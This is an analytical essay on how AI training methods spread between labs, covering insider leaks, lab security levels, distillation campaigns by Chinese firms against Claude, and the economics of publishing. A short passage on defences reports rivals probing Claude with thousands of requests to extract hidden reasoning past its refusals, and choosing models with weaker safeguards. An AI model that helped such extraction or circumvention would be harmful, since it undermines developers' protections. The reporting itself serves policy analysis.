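These ratings are judgements about what attackers could do, not counts of past attacks. Most participants were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. Their view that people are the weak point is still credible, because firewalls can't stop staff from talking to outsiders.

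Brass-Gershovich and colleagues then describe five levels of security, each designed to stop a stronger attacker. The levels are cumulative.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | What it adds to daily work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with several days and $1,000 | Basic measures such as encrypted disks and a second check at login |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it; staff get security training and formal exit procedures |
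| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or a dishonest employee | No personal devices for research; spot checks; software that looks for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, $10 million and a state's support | Remote work only from approved places; strict travel rules; reporting of relationships; reviews of publications and social media |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a leading state's support | No remote work on secret methods; isolated buildings; vetting similar to a government's; possibly living quarters on site |

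Even RAND's fifth level requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. Many laboratories probably already meet the first two levels. The third resembles what defence contractors do. The fourth and fifth would change how a laboratory works, and some of their measures might need a government's help and take years to set up.

### The cost of dividing up knowledge

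The main defence at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secret work so that each person learns only what their own job requires. By the earlier calculation, if a laboratory reduces the number of people who know a method from 50 to five, the chance that none of them leaves within six months rises from 6% to 76%.

At the second level this is an informal habit. At the third, each compartment has a code name, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. At the fourth, the computer system stops even an administrator in one compartment from reading another compartment's files. At the fifth, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

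AI tools can defeat these arrangements. A coding assistant with access to all of a laboratory's software might suggest one team's secret technique to an engineer on another team. To prevent this, the laboratory must also limit what each assistant can access, which makes the assistants less useful.

Compartments especially hinder AI research because a result often depends on several parts of the training process. ByteDance's improvements to DeepSeek's algorithm, for example, involved the choice of problems, the scoring and weighting of long answers, and the limits on each update. Teams that couldn't compare results would probably have taken longer to find this combination. GCHQ had a similar handicap with public-key encryption because outside mathematicians couldn't help.

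Secrecy can eventually set a laboratory back more than it helps if it slows the laboratory's own research. Suppose that strict compartments keep each method from rivals for three extra months but slow the laboratory's research by 10%. After a year, the laboratory is 1.2 months behind where it would otherwise have been. After two and a half years, it is three months behind, which cancels the gain, and the delay keeps growing. These figures apply if rivals' own research continues at the same speed. If rivals mostly copy the laboratory, they slow down too, and its lead lasts longer.

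Nobody has measured how much compartments slow AI research, so the 10% is only an illustration. RAND's experts agreed that the strictest measures would be expensive but disagreed about whether they were worth it. Strict rules could also encourage researchers to leave. A researcher who must report new relationships and ask permission to travel may prefer a rival with fewer rules, and would bring years of knowledge to it.

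A laboratory could avoid most of these drawbacks by guarding only a few methods for a short time. Five people may be enough to develop a method on small models, but many more engineers need to understand it once the laboratory uses it in a full training run, which makes it much harder to keep secret.

### Do insiders know much that is worth leaking?

Buck and Anders are sceptical that AI companies have many important secrets about methods. Buck would value working inside a frontier company about as much as seeing all the semi-public information about AI from 2.5 months in the future. Company employees Buck asked gave similar answers, though this was not a proper survey. Buck thinks the companies can't have that much "secret sauce", partly because open-weight models are not far behind despite having less compute and worse data.

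The estimate does not mean that secrets last for 2.5 months. An employee learns mainly about one company, while the hypothetical forecast would include public news about all of them. A secret could last for two years and still be less useful to Buck than 2.5 months of announcements from every company. Buck also hears more rumours than most outsiders, which makes a job inside a company look less informative.

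More importantly, Buck was judging how useful the information is for making AI safe. Buck thinks none of the publicly known changes in network design since OpenAI's first GPT model matter for understanding whether a model will behave as intended, but many of those changes were valuable to competitors. The essay also acknowledges that distillation has probably helped open-weight models, so their developers may be further behind in methods than in results.

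Meta's offers seem at first to contradict the sceptical view. If researchers know few secrets, why would a company pay hundreds of millions of dollars for one of them? The answer is partly the size of the budgets. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on training and experiments, and a recruit brings a technique that makes all of it 5% more efficient. The company saves about $480 million in the first year. If methods improve threefold a year, ordinary progress would deliver the same 5% in

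ln 1.05 / ln 3 ≈ 0.044 years, or about 16 days.

A very high price is therefore compatible with a secret that puts the buyer only about two weeks ahead.

The offers also paid for the researchers' future work. Meta approached people at Apple, according to OODA Loop. Apple has not been a frontier laboratory, so its staff presumably knew fewer frontier methods. This suggests that Meta wanted talent as well as knowledge, although nobody outside the company can say how much each mattered.

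The recruits' later results are a better test of how much leaked than their pay. Nine months after the hiring campaign began, Meta released Muse Spark, which matched a Claude model only two months older. Meta also had plenty of chips, so this wasn't due to its new staff alone. But by July, thezvi's ranking put Meta roughly six months or more behind OpenAI and Anthropic. People who changed jobs in the summer of 2025 could tell Meta only what their old employers had discovered by then.

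## What can a rival gain by training on a model's outputs?

Training on a model's answers, known as distillation, can give a rival much of the model's ability even if the rival never learns how the developer trained it. Distillation therefore shortens the capability lag while the training method stays secret. Its effect is hard to measure, but a rough estimate from Epoch AI implies that it brings a follower with little compute about two to seven months closer to the frontier.

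### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Before a language model writes a word, it gives every possible next word a probability, and software then picks one. Distillation in the strict sense trains a student model to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher gives a word w the probability p(w) and the student gives it q(w), the training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

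−Σ p(w) ln q(w),

added up over all possible words. The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose that after "She opened the", the teacher gives "door" 50%, "window" 30% and "letter" 20%. From this one example, the student learns that all three words make sense and how likely each is.

Companies that sell access to a closed model usually send customers only the text, so a rival would see just "door". The rival can still train its own model to write "door" there, but it needs many more examples to learn about the other two words. This looser kind of distillation amounts to fine-tuning (further training) on answers another model wrote.

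*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) traces the strict version of distillation to Google researchers, who designed it in 2015 for recognising images and speech. Today the word usually means having one model write training data for another. Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, notes that AI companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models.

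A rival can also use a stronger model to grade its own model's attempts or to write practice problems. A good grader is valuable for reinforcement learning because a program can check a sum but not the quality of a legal argument. AI companies count this as distillation too, although the rival's model isn't imitating the stronger one.

None of these practices reveals the teacher's training method. An answer contains nothing about the learning rate, practice problems or scoring rules that the model's developer used. A transcript of the model's reasoning shows habits such as checking a result, but not how the developer trained the model to have them. A follower's method lag may even grow, because a company that can copy answers has less reason to look for the method.

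### What the American companies reported

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
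| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and answers to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, use of software tools, and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of software tools |

Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival can evidently start copying a new model almost as soon as it is released.

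None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. According to Lawfare, Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini, less than a hundredth of the number of MiniMax's exchanges with Claude.

Anthropic reported much larger numbers in September. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies. Alibaba's was the largest, with 151 million exchanges between May and July and a peak of nearly three million a day. Anthropic counted 23 million from Moonshot in the same months and 12 million from DeepSeek in two weeks of July.

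Some of this traffic came from the Chinese companies' own customers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, showed them Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A company can also distill a model without querying it, by buying transcripts of its exchanges with users. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from services that people used to access Claude.

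Toner said there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. But the counts measure how hard the companies tried, not how much they gained. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has an interest in making distillation look important because it competes with these companies and argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for restricting chip exports.

### The accusation over Kimi K3

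In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale to build Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and said that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

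Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, responded that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Other researchers also said that evidence was lacking, and some pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

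The dates show that Moonshot could not have built all of Kimi K3 from Fable's answers, but it could have added some of them in the last days of post-training. It could also have used answers from older Claude models, which it had been copying for months if Anthropic's figures are right.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) repeated the claim about Fable in a joint advisory, stating that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable data to train Kimi K3. This fits poorly with Anthropic's report from the same month, which says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Z.ai. There is therefore good evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, but only weak evidence that it distilled Fable in particular.

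The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflict. The account lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 a month before Claude 3.7 and seven months before GPT-5. Only later versions could have been trained on those models' answers. The original R1 could have learned from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o did not reason at length before answering, so the list is no reason to doubt that DeepSeek worked out its reasoning method itself.

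### How much compute distillation saves

The clearest measurements come from DeepSeek's own distillation. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1, and Epoch AI compared the results. MATH is a larger set of competition problems than the AIME, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used for each token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
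| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, trained on R1's answers | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A 32-billion-weight Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME. When DeepSeek and ByteDance applied reinforcement learning to the same model, it scored only 47% and 50% respectively. A developer with a model of that size therefore gained more from R1's answers than from reinforcement learning, the method used to train R1.

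They were also cheap to use. Epoch AI's Anson Ho puts the text needed to distill R1 at around four billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass over that text with the 32-billion-weight model takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about one five-thousandth of what R1 took. This leaves out the much larger cost of pretraining the Qwen model, which a follower must still pay.

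To estimate how much pretraining distillation saves overall, Ho asked how much an ordinary model would need to score as well as a distilled one. It would need several times as much as the distilled model for the science questions and at least a hundred times as much for MATH. Ho distrusted such a large difference between two tests and looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Its developers had made other improvements too, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

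Ho treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled from larger ones. They probably have several times fewer weights than the larger models, but people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time. This example may also overstate how well distillation would work for a rival, because OpenAI can use its own models' full probabilities and raw reasoning, which a rival normally can't get. Ho guessed from this patchy evidence that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold.

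MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times the amount needed to distill R1. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. MiniMax's total would average about 7,700 tokens per exchange. If Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges were equally long, Moonshot got about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek a little over one billion. DeepSeek's total would be too small to repeat even the Qwen experiment, though a small number of gradings can still be useful.

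### From compute to months

The saving converts into time in the same way as the compute gap. If effective compute grows g-fold a year, an s-fold saving is worth ln s / ln g years. The table assumes training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Compute saved by distillation | Months gained if methods improve threefold a year | Months gained if methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.1 | 2.1 |
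| Threefold | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Fivefold | 7.1 | 4.9 |

A follower with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of the compute would trail by about ten months without distillation. At the slower rate of improvement in methods, a threefold saving in compute from distillation would cut the lag to about five months. That is within the range testers have measured for open-weight models, but "several-fold" is too vague for the match to count as confirmation.

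Distillation also can't start until the teacher is available. If a follower needs one month to collect answers and two to train and test its model, it will release that model at least three months after the teacher's release, however much compute it saves.

A rival gains most when it has a strong pretrained model but lacks a skill that another company has just trained into its model. Many developers were in this position after reasoning models appeared. Distillation helps less when the rival's pretrained model is far behind, because the other model's answers build on knowledge that the rival's model may not have.

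### What copied answers leave out

Small student models lose a lot of their teacher's ability, especially on hard problems. Between the largest and smallest Qwen models in the table, the score falls by 10 percentage points on MATH and by 44 on AIME, which is harder. Ho would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities. This limit matters for a university group or someone who wants to run a model on a laptop, but it hardly affects Moonshot, whose models are among the largest.

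Distilled models also tend to be narrower than their test scores suggest. OpenAI's mini models often do worse than their teachers on questions that require recalling many facts. A follower that trains on answers about programming gets a model that is good at programming, which public tests cover heavily.

Training on a model's outputs also works less well for long tasks. If a student model copies each step correctly 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result, it will finish a 100-step task only 37% of the time. A good teacher model rarely goes wrong, so its transcripts contain few examples of recovering from the kinds of mistakes the student makes. Reinforcement learning deals with this by letting the student make its own mistakes and scoring the results. A follower that wants a model to do long tasks therefore needs its own practice environments and the chips to run them. This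 is Lambert's main reason for doubting that distillation explains Z.ai's progress with GLM-5.3.

Anthropic's later findings weaken that argument somewhat. Z.ai had used Claude to write practice tasks, solve them, set up the tests and judge other models' answers. Xiaomi had used it to reconstruct software projects from transcripts for a model to practise on. A follower can't get a developer's practice environments from its model, but it can use the model to help build new ones. It still has to run the reinforcement learning itself.

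Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much these contributions matter. The American security agencies call distillation the "critical core" of those companies' development and say it shortens development significantly, but they give no figure. Toner told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and that it can let them speed up or skip some training phases but can't copy a whole model. Toner's view fits Ho's estimate better, since even a fivefold saving would not close a tenfold gap.

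### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking?

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than its general scores would predict. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced requests about attacking computers, so a set of answers collected from Claude would contain little about hacking. If Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, trained the model on such answers, it would have copied Claude's programming skills but not its hacking skills. The British and American testers switched off such filters on the American models, so they measured skills that paying customers could hardly use.

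The explanation is plausible, but it comes from The Decoder rather than the testers, and some of the evidence is against it. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could help a student model acquire dangerous hacking skills even when the copied exchanges contained little about hacking, because better general reasoning carries over. Kimi K3 was also months behind in very hard mathematics, which no safety filter blocks. A shortage of reinforcement learning on difficult problems would account for both weaknesses.

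GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a follower can fill such a gap. According to Anthropic, before the model's release Z.ai turned public records of software flaws into hacking challenges and collected another American company's solutions to them. Z.ai used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade those solutions. It also gave GLM-5.3 much more practice of its own, so the rise in the model's hacking scores can't be credited to the collected solutions or the practice alone.

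### Defences and ways around them

Developers can make copied answers less useful by hiding the model's reasoning. A model trained only on the final answers to hard problems gets no examples of the steps that led to them. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1, and Claude now shows a summary instead. Rivals have kept looking for ways to recover the full text. One company tested more than 12,000 requests on Claude, which refused most of them, but the few that worked were enough for a larger campaign. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in August that researchers had published simple ways to recover the reasoning, and wondered why American laboratories were asking the government for help before fixing the problem. Anthropic has since added further protections.

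Blocking accounts has worked poorly. When Anthropic banned the accounts it found before February, others replaced them within hours, Just Security reported. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Alibaba lost a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic may have become better at spotting campaigns between February and September, but that is unlikely to explain the growth from 16 million exchanges to 151 million from Alibaba alone. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Toner warned that strict checks will also catch legitimate customers.

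Z.ai first tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, but gave up because Fable's filters on dangerous subjects spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and the other company's model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. If several companies sell models of similar ability, a rival can copy whichever has the weakest protection.

Restricting who may use a model looks more effective. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it never offered to the general public. But Anthropic gave up sales by restricting access, and Z.ai still came close to Mythos Preview's hacking skills by other means within about four months.

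The security agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers when a company suspects that a customer is distilling. A rival that trained on those answers would get a worse model, and might not notice until it had paid for the training. The risk is that an innocent customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

### What the US government did in 2026

On 23 April Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. He acknowledged in the memo that the resulting models lack some of the originals' abilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). ASIS International reported that the White House planned to tell AI companies about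 the attempts it knew of, help them coordinate their defences and look for ways to hold foreign groups accountable.

Lawfare doubted that this would worry Chinese laboratories, and the dates of Alibaba's campaign support that doubt. According to Anthropic's first account, as Uren (2026) relayed it, the campaign began on 22 April, the day before the memo, and continued until 5 June. According to Anthropic's September count, Alibaba was still active in July.

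Bada (2026) reports in *Kimi a-t-il copié Anthropic ?* that the Treasury threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July, but thinks the accusation holds up poorly to technical scrutiny. In their September advisory, the security agencies named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. The agencies urged American companies to share information with one another and with cloud providers, because a rival that spreads its requests over several services may look harmless to each one.

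The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is still the best sign that tighter defences are slowing anyone down, though the new limits on renting chips may be adding to it. If the defences hold, secrecy about training methods will become more valuable, because followers that can no longer copy a skill from a model's answers will have to find out how to train it.

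## What happens if one capable laboratory publishes?

Once any laboratory that knows a method publishes it, every other developer can copy it instead of having to discover it. A method known to several laboratories therefore stays secret only until the first of them publishes it.

Suppose that eight laboratories know a method, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that the method is still secret after a year is

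0.9^8 ≈ 43%.

At that rate, the method has an even chance of becoming public within ten months. If one of the eight laboratories has only a 50% chance of keeping the method secret, the chance that all eight do so falls to 24%. The other seven can bring this back up to 47% by each raising their own chance from 90% to 99%, but they can't raise it above 50%.

Laboratories face similar pressures, so their decisions are probably not independent. If all eight always acted alike, there would be a 90% chance of the method staying secret for a year. On the other hand, more laboratories will find the method as time passes, and each of them might publish it.

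### Two theories of a shared secret

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes public goods, which benefit a whole group, by how people's contributions combine. The group gets only as much of a weakest-link good as its smallest contributor provides, whereas only the largest contribution counts toward a best-shot good. Secrecy among laboratories is a weakest-link good for those who want it, while published knowledge is closer to a best-shot good because one thorough paper can serve everybody.

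Hirshleifer concluded that people neglect weakest-link goods less than ordinary public goods, because nobody can leave the work to others when one failure ruins the result. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this with volunteers and found the predicted pattern. This would be encouraging for secrecy if every laboratory wanted it, but a company trailing the leaders may gain more from publishing.

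The philosophers Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a related problem that arises even when everyone means well. Each of N people can take some action whose true value to the world is V. Each estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If V is in fact negative, the chance that at least one of them acts is

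1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) is the chance that an error is smaller than x. Take V = −1 and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person alone would wrongly act 16% of the time. With four people the chance is about 50%, and with eight it is 75%. The decision falls to whoever is most optimistic, so the group acts too often, although no individual is biased.

Hirshleifer's rule fits AI laboratories better than the unilateralist's curse does, because it describes how their choices combine regardless of their motives. His hopeful conclusion doesn't carry over, since it requires everyone to want the secret kept. The unilateralist's curse assumes that the laboratories all aim at the common good and differ only in judgement, but DeepSeek and Moonshot have commercial reasons to publish. It would apply to laboratories that withheld methods for safety and disagreed about whether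 to withhold a particular one.

The same arithmetic helps when publication would do good, because at least one laboratory will probably publish even if most are too cautious. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action in general and notes that people sometimes invoke the curse to stop others from acting.

### From DeepSeek's papers to other companies' models

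DeepSeek is the clearest example of a capable laboratory that publishes. Other Chinese companies have built several of its methods into their leading models.

| DeepSeek's method | First published | Some later users |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm | February 2024 | ByteDance (March 2025); Z.ai's models before GLM-5.2 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | Kimi K2 (July 2025); GLM-5 (February 2026); Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
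| Load balancing by adjusting scores | August 2024 | Kimi K3, in a revised form |
| DeepSeek sparse attention | September 2025 | GLM-5 (February 2026); Meituan's LongCat-2.0, in a revised form |

Two of these methods reduce the computing resources that attention uses. As a model reads or writes each token, attention compares it with the earlier ones, so the model keeps a record of every earlier token in memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses that record. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, ordinary attention in a model with Kimi K3's dimensions would need 49,152 bytes per token in each layer, while the compressed version needs 1,152. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes that model's attention as "similar to DeepSeek-V3".

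Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. With ordinary attention, a text twice as long takes four times the work. DeepSeek added a small component, the indexer, that gives each earlier token s a quick score for its relevance to the current token t:

I(t, s) = Σ w_j · max(0, q_j · k_s), summed over j.

Here k_s is a short list of numbers representing the earlier token, each q_j represents one kind of information relevant to the current token, and w_j is its weight. The model then applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, skipping about 98% of a 128,000-token text. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the formula and points to working code, released "to specify the details unambiguously".

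Z.ai released GLM-5 with this design less than five months after DeepSeek first published it. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the team took a model with ordinary attention, trained the indexer alone for 1,000 steps, and then trained the whole model on another 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for its own conversion, about 47 times as many. On four long-text tests, the converted model scored higher than the original on two, the same on one and lower on one. DeepSeek was trying an unproven design and may have trained longer than necessary, so Z.ai's saving may not come entirely from reading its paper.

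Z.ai had more trouble with multi-head latent attention. A model that combined it with Muon, the training algorithm Z.ai was using, scored 48.9 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, against 53.3 for an older design. The team raised the score to 51.8 by changing how Muon updates the attention weights. DeepSeek had trained with a different algorithm, so its papers did not cover this problem.

Other companies have since improved on the published designs. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, found that with a million tokens the indexer took up 90% of an attention layer's running time, because it still scores every earlier token. Meituan's researchers had neighbouring layers share one set of choices and narrowed the search in stages. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similarly runs the indexer in only one layer out of four, which the company says cuts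 the calculation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a million tokens.

Moonshot revised DeepSeek's load-balancing method. Most layers of Kimi K3 contain 896 small networks, called experts, and send each token to 16 of them. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the rest stop learning. After each training step, DeepSeek's method lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises the scores of underused ones by a fixed amount. With nearly a thousand experts, a fixed amount is either too large or corrects the imbalance too slowly, so Moonshot calculates the correction from the scores themselves.

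Z.ai stopped using GRPO, the algorithm that compares each attempt at a problem with the average of a group, when it trained GLM-5.2. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from the online school DeepLearning.AI, the model's practice tasks ran so long that the team had to cut attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average. The team switched to Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm OpenAI published in 2017 that uses a second model to judge each attempt.

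The dates in the table are a poor measure of how long copying takes. A company usually adopts a new design when it next trains a large model, and it may wait for proof that the design is worth adopting. GRPO had been public for almost a year before R1 showed how much the method could achieve.

### What the 2026 reports reveal and omit

Moonshot said little about how it had trained Kimi K3 when it announced the model in July 2026. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* listed the training data and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot published a 47-page technical report later that month, along with the weights.

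The report describes the network in detail and explains much of the post-training. Moonshot trained nine "teacher" models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and distilled them into one model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* recounts that the company created 51.2 million sandboxes, isolated virtual computers where the model could practise, across training and testing. Moonshot also released the software that runs those sandboxes and the code that spreads the experts across many chips.

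Moonshot did not release the training data. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* points out that the company explained only how it collected the data, so nobody could reproduce the model from scratch.

Moonshot published Kimi K3's main attention design in October 2025, in a test model with 48 billion weights. Competitors did not learn until nine months later that the design also worked in a model with 2.8 trillion weights.

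Z.ai's openness has varied from one model to the next. *GLM-5 Scales Up* noted that the company disclosed few details when it launched GLM-5. Its later technical report gave the amount of training text, some of the learning rates and the results of several designs that had done worse. For GLM-5.2, Z.ai described changes to the attention and the reinforcement learning but withheld the training data and some of the methods. It attributed GLM-5.3's gains to more practice tasks and more compute. A competitor can learn from this where to spend money, but doesn't get the tasks.

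These companies explain their network designs most fully and share least about their data. A developer that copies GLM-5's attention mechanism therefore still has to build or buy its own practice tasks, which now account for much of the improvement in new models.

### What a follower can't give away

A laboratory that trails the frontier can publish only what it has found. Suppose that three leading laboratories know a method and each has a 97% chance of keeping it secret for a year. The chance that all three keep it secret is about 91%, and DeepSeek's openness doesn't change that as long as DeepSeek doesn't know the method. But if DeepSeek finds it after eight months and publishes at once, the method becomes public then, even if all three leaders have kept it secret.

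Within about four months of o1-preview's release, DeepSeek's R1 paper made a method for training reasoning models available to every developer, including those that might not have found one alone. How long a small company or university had to wait depended less on its own ability to rediscover the method than on the ability of the most capable follower willing to publish.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories knows how many of their methods no follower has found. Ho, at Epoch AI, thinks many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the companies with the most compute. According to Interconnects, OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better internal models than Z.ai and Moonshot. This is only indirect evidence of secret methods, because better models could also come from more compute.

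The leaders can read followers' papers too, so sparse attention may not have narrowed the gap between them, although outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses it. The surest effect of publishing is that followers become more alike. In its Kimi K3 report, Moonshot warned that if open developers keep applying better post-training to models of similar size, their results will converge while the best closed models pull further ahead.

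The weakest-link argument is stronger for weights than for methods, because a single open-weight release gives the model's abilities to anyone with enough chips to run it. Interconnects made this point about safeguards against misuse, writing that the spread of capabilities "is determined by the lowest common denominator".

### Why companies publish

Most of the evidence about motives concerns open weights. Releasing weights and explaining a method are separate decisions, but some motives apply to both. Companies such as Moonshot often do both together.

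One reason to publish is reputation. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) observed that openness brings prestige and helps smaller laboratories win global attention. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that the most popular papers on its platform come largely from Chinese organisations, including DeepSeek and ByteDance. A well-known paper can also attract researchers who want credit for their work, some of whom DeepMind's publication rules may have put off.

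Openness can also bring in customers. Yicai Global's *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* explains that customers can run an open-weight model on their own machines. Z.ai has reportedly reached $1 billion in annual revenue, helped by a strong business installing models on customers' machines. Rai (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months.

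Chinese policy also favours openness. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes China as having gone "all in" on open-source AI, with wide adoption leading to improvements and then to more adoption. According to the Taipei Times article, there is also a strategic motive, since giving models away weakens the advantage American companies hope to get from their spending on data centres.

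A follower also gives up less by publishing than a leader would. If the leaders already know the method, the follower loses only its advantage over other followers.

### Signs of retreat

A laboratory that publishes may later stop, because prestige doesn't pay for training runs. In July 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote an essay entitled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep the weights of its next model closed and to offer open versions "eventually", according to Epoch AI.

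Alibaba has repeatedly changed its position on releasing model weights. In spring 2026 it offered two new Qwen models only through its own cloud service, and Z.ai kept the weights of GLM-5-Turbo closed. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to a need to make money. In August Alibaba promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model at the time, according to Zhang (2026) in the state-run Global Times article *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. In November it kept the weights of that model's successor closed, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

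Some companies have become more open. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models in 2025, citing DeepSeek's example. On this evidence, companies have switched back and forth more than they have steadily retreated from openness.

Withholding a model's weights makes its training methods harder to learn, because experts can recover some techniques by studying the weights. But methods can still spread after a few developers stop publishing. Suppose five followers know a method and each independently has a 40% chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one does is 92%. With two such followers it is 64%, and with one it is 40%. If the one that remains is as open as DeepSeek has been, methods may spread almost as fast as before.

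### Could laboratories agree to withhold methods?

No laboratory appears to have publicly proposed that competitors agree to withhold training methods. The nearest idea is the "principle of conformity", which Bostrom and colleagues propose as a counter to the unilateralist's curse. Under this principle, anyone who could act alone for the common good should be more reluctant to do so. In one version of their model, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. If four people could act, each should do so only if their estimate exceeds one standard deviation of the error in the estimates. They can follow this rule without talking to one another, but they need a rough idea of how many others could act.

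Laboratories would struggle to discuss whether to publish a method without helping it spread. Describing the method would reveal it to those that hadn't found it. If they discussed only its effects, those laboratories would still learn that it was worth looking for.

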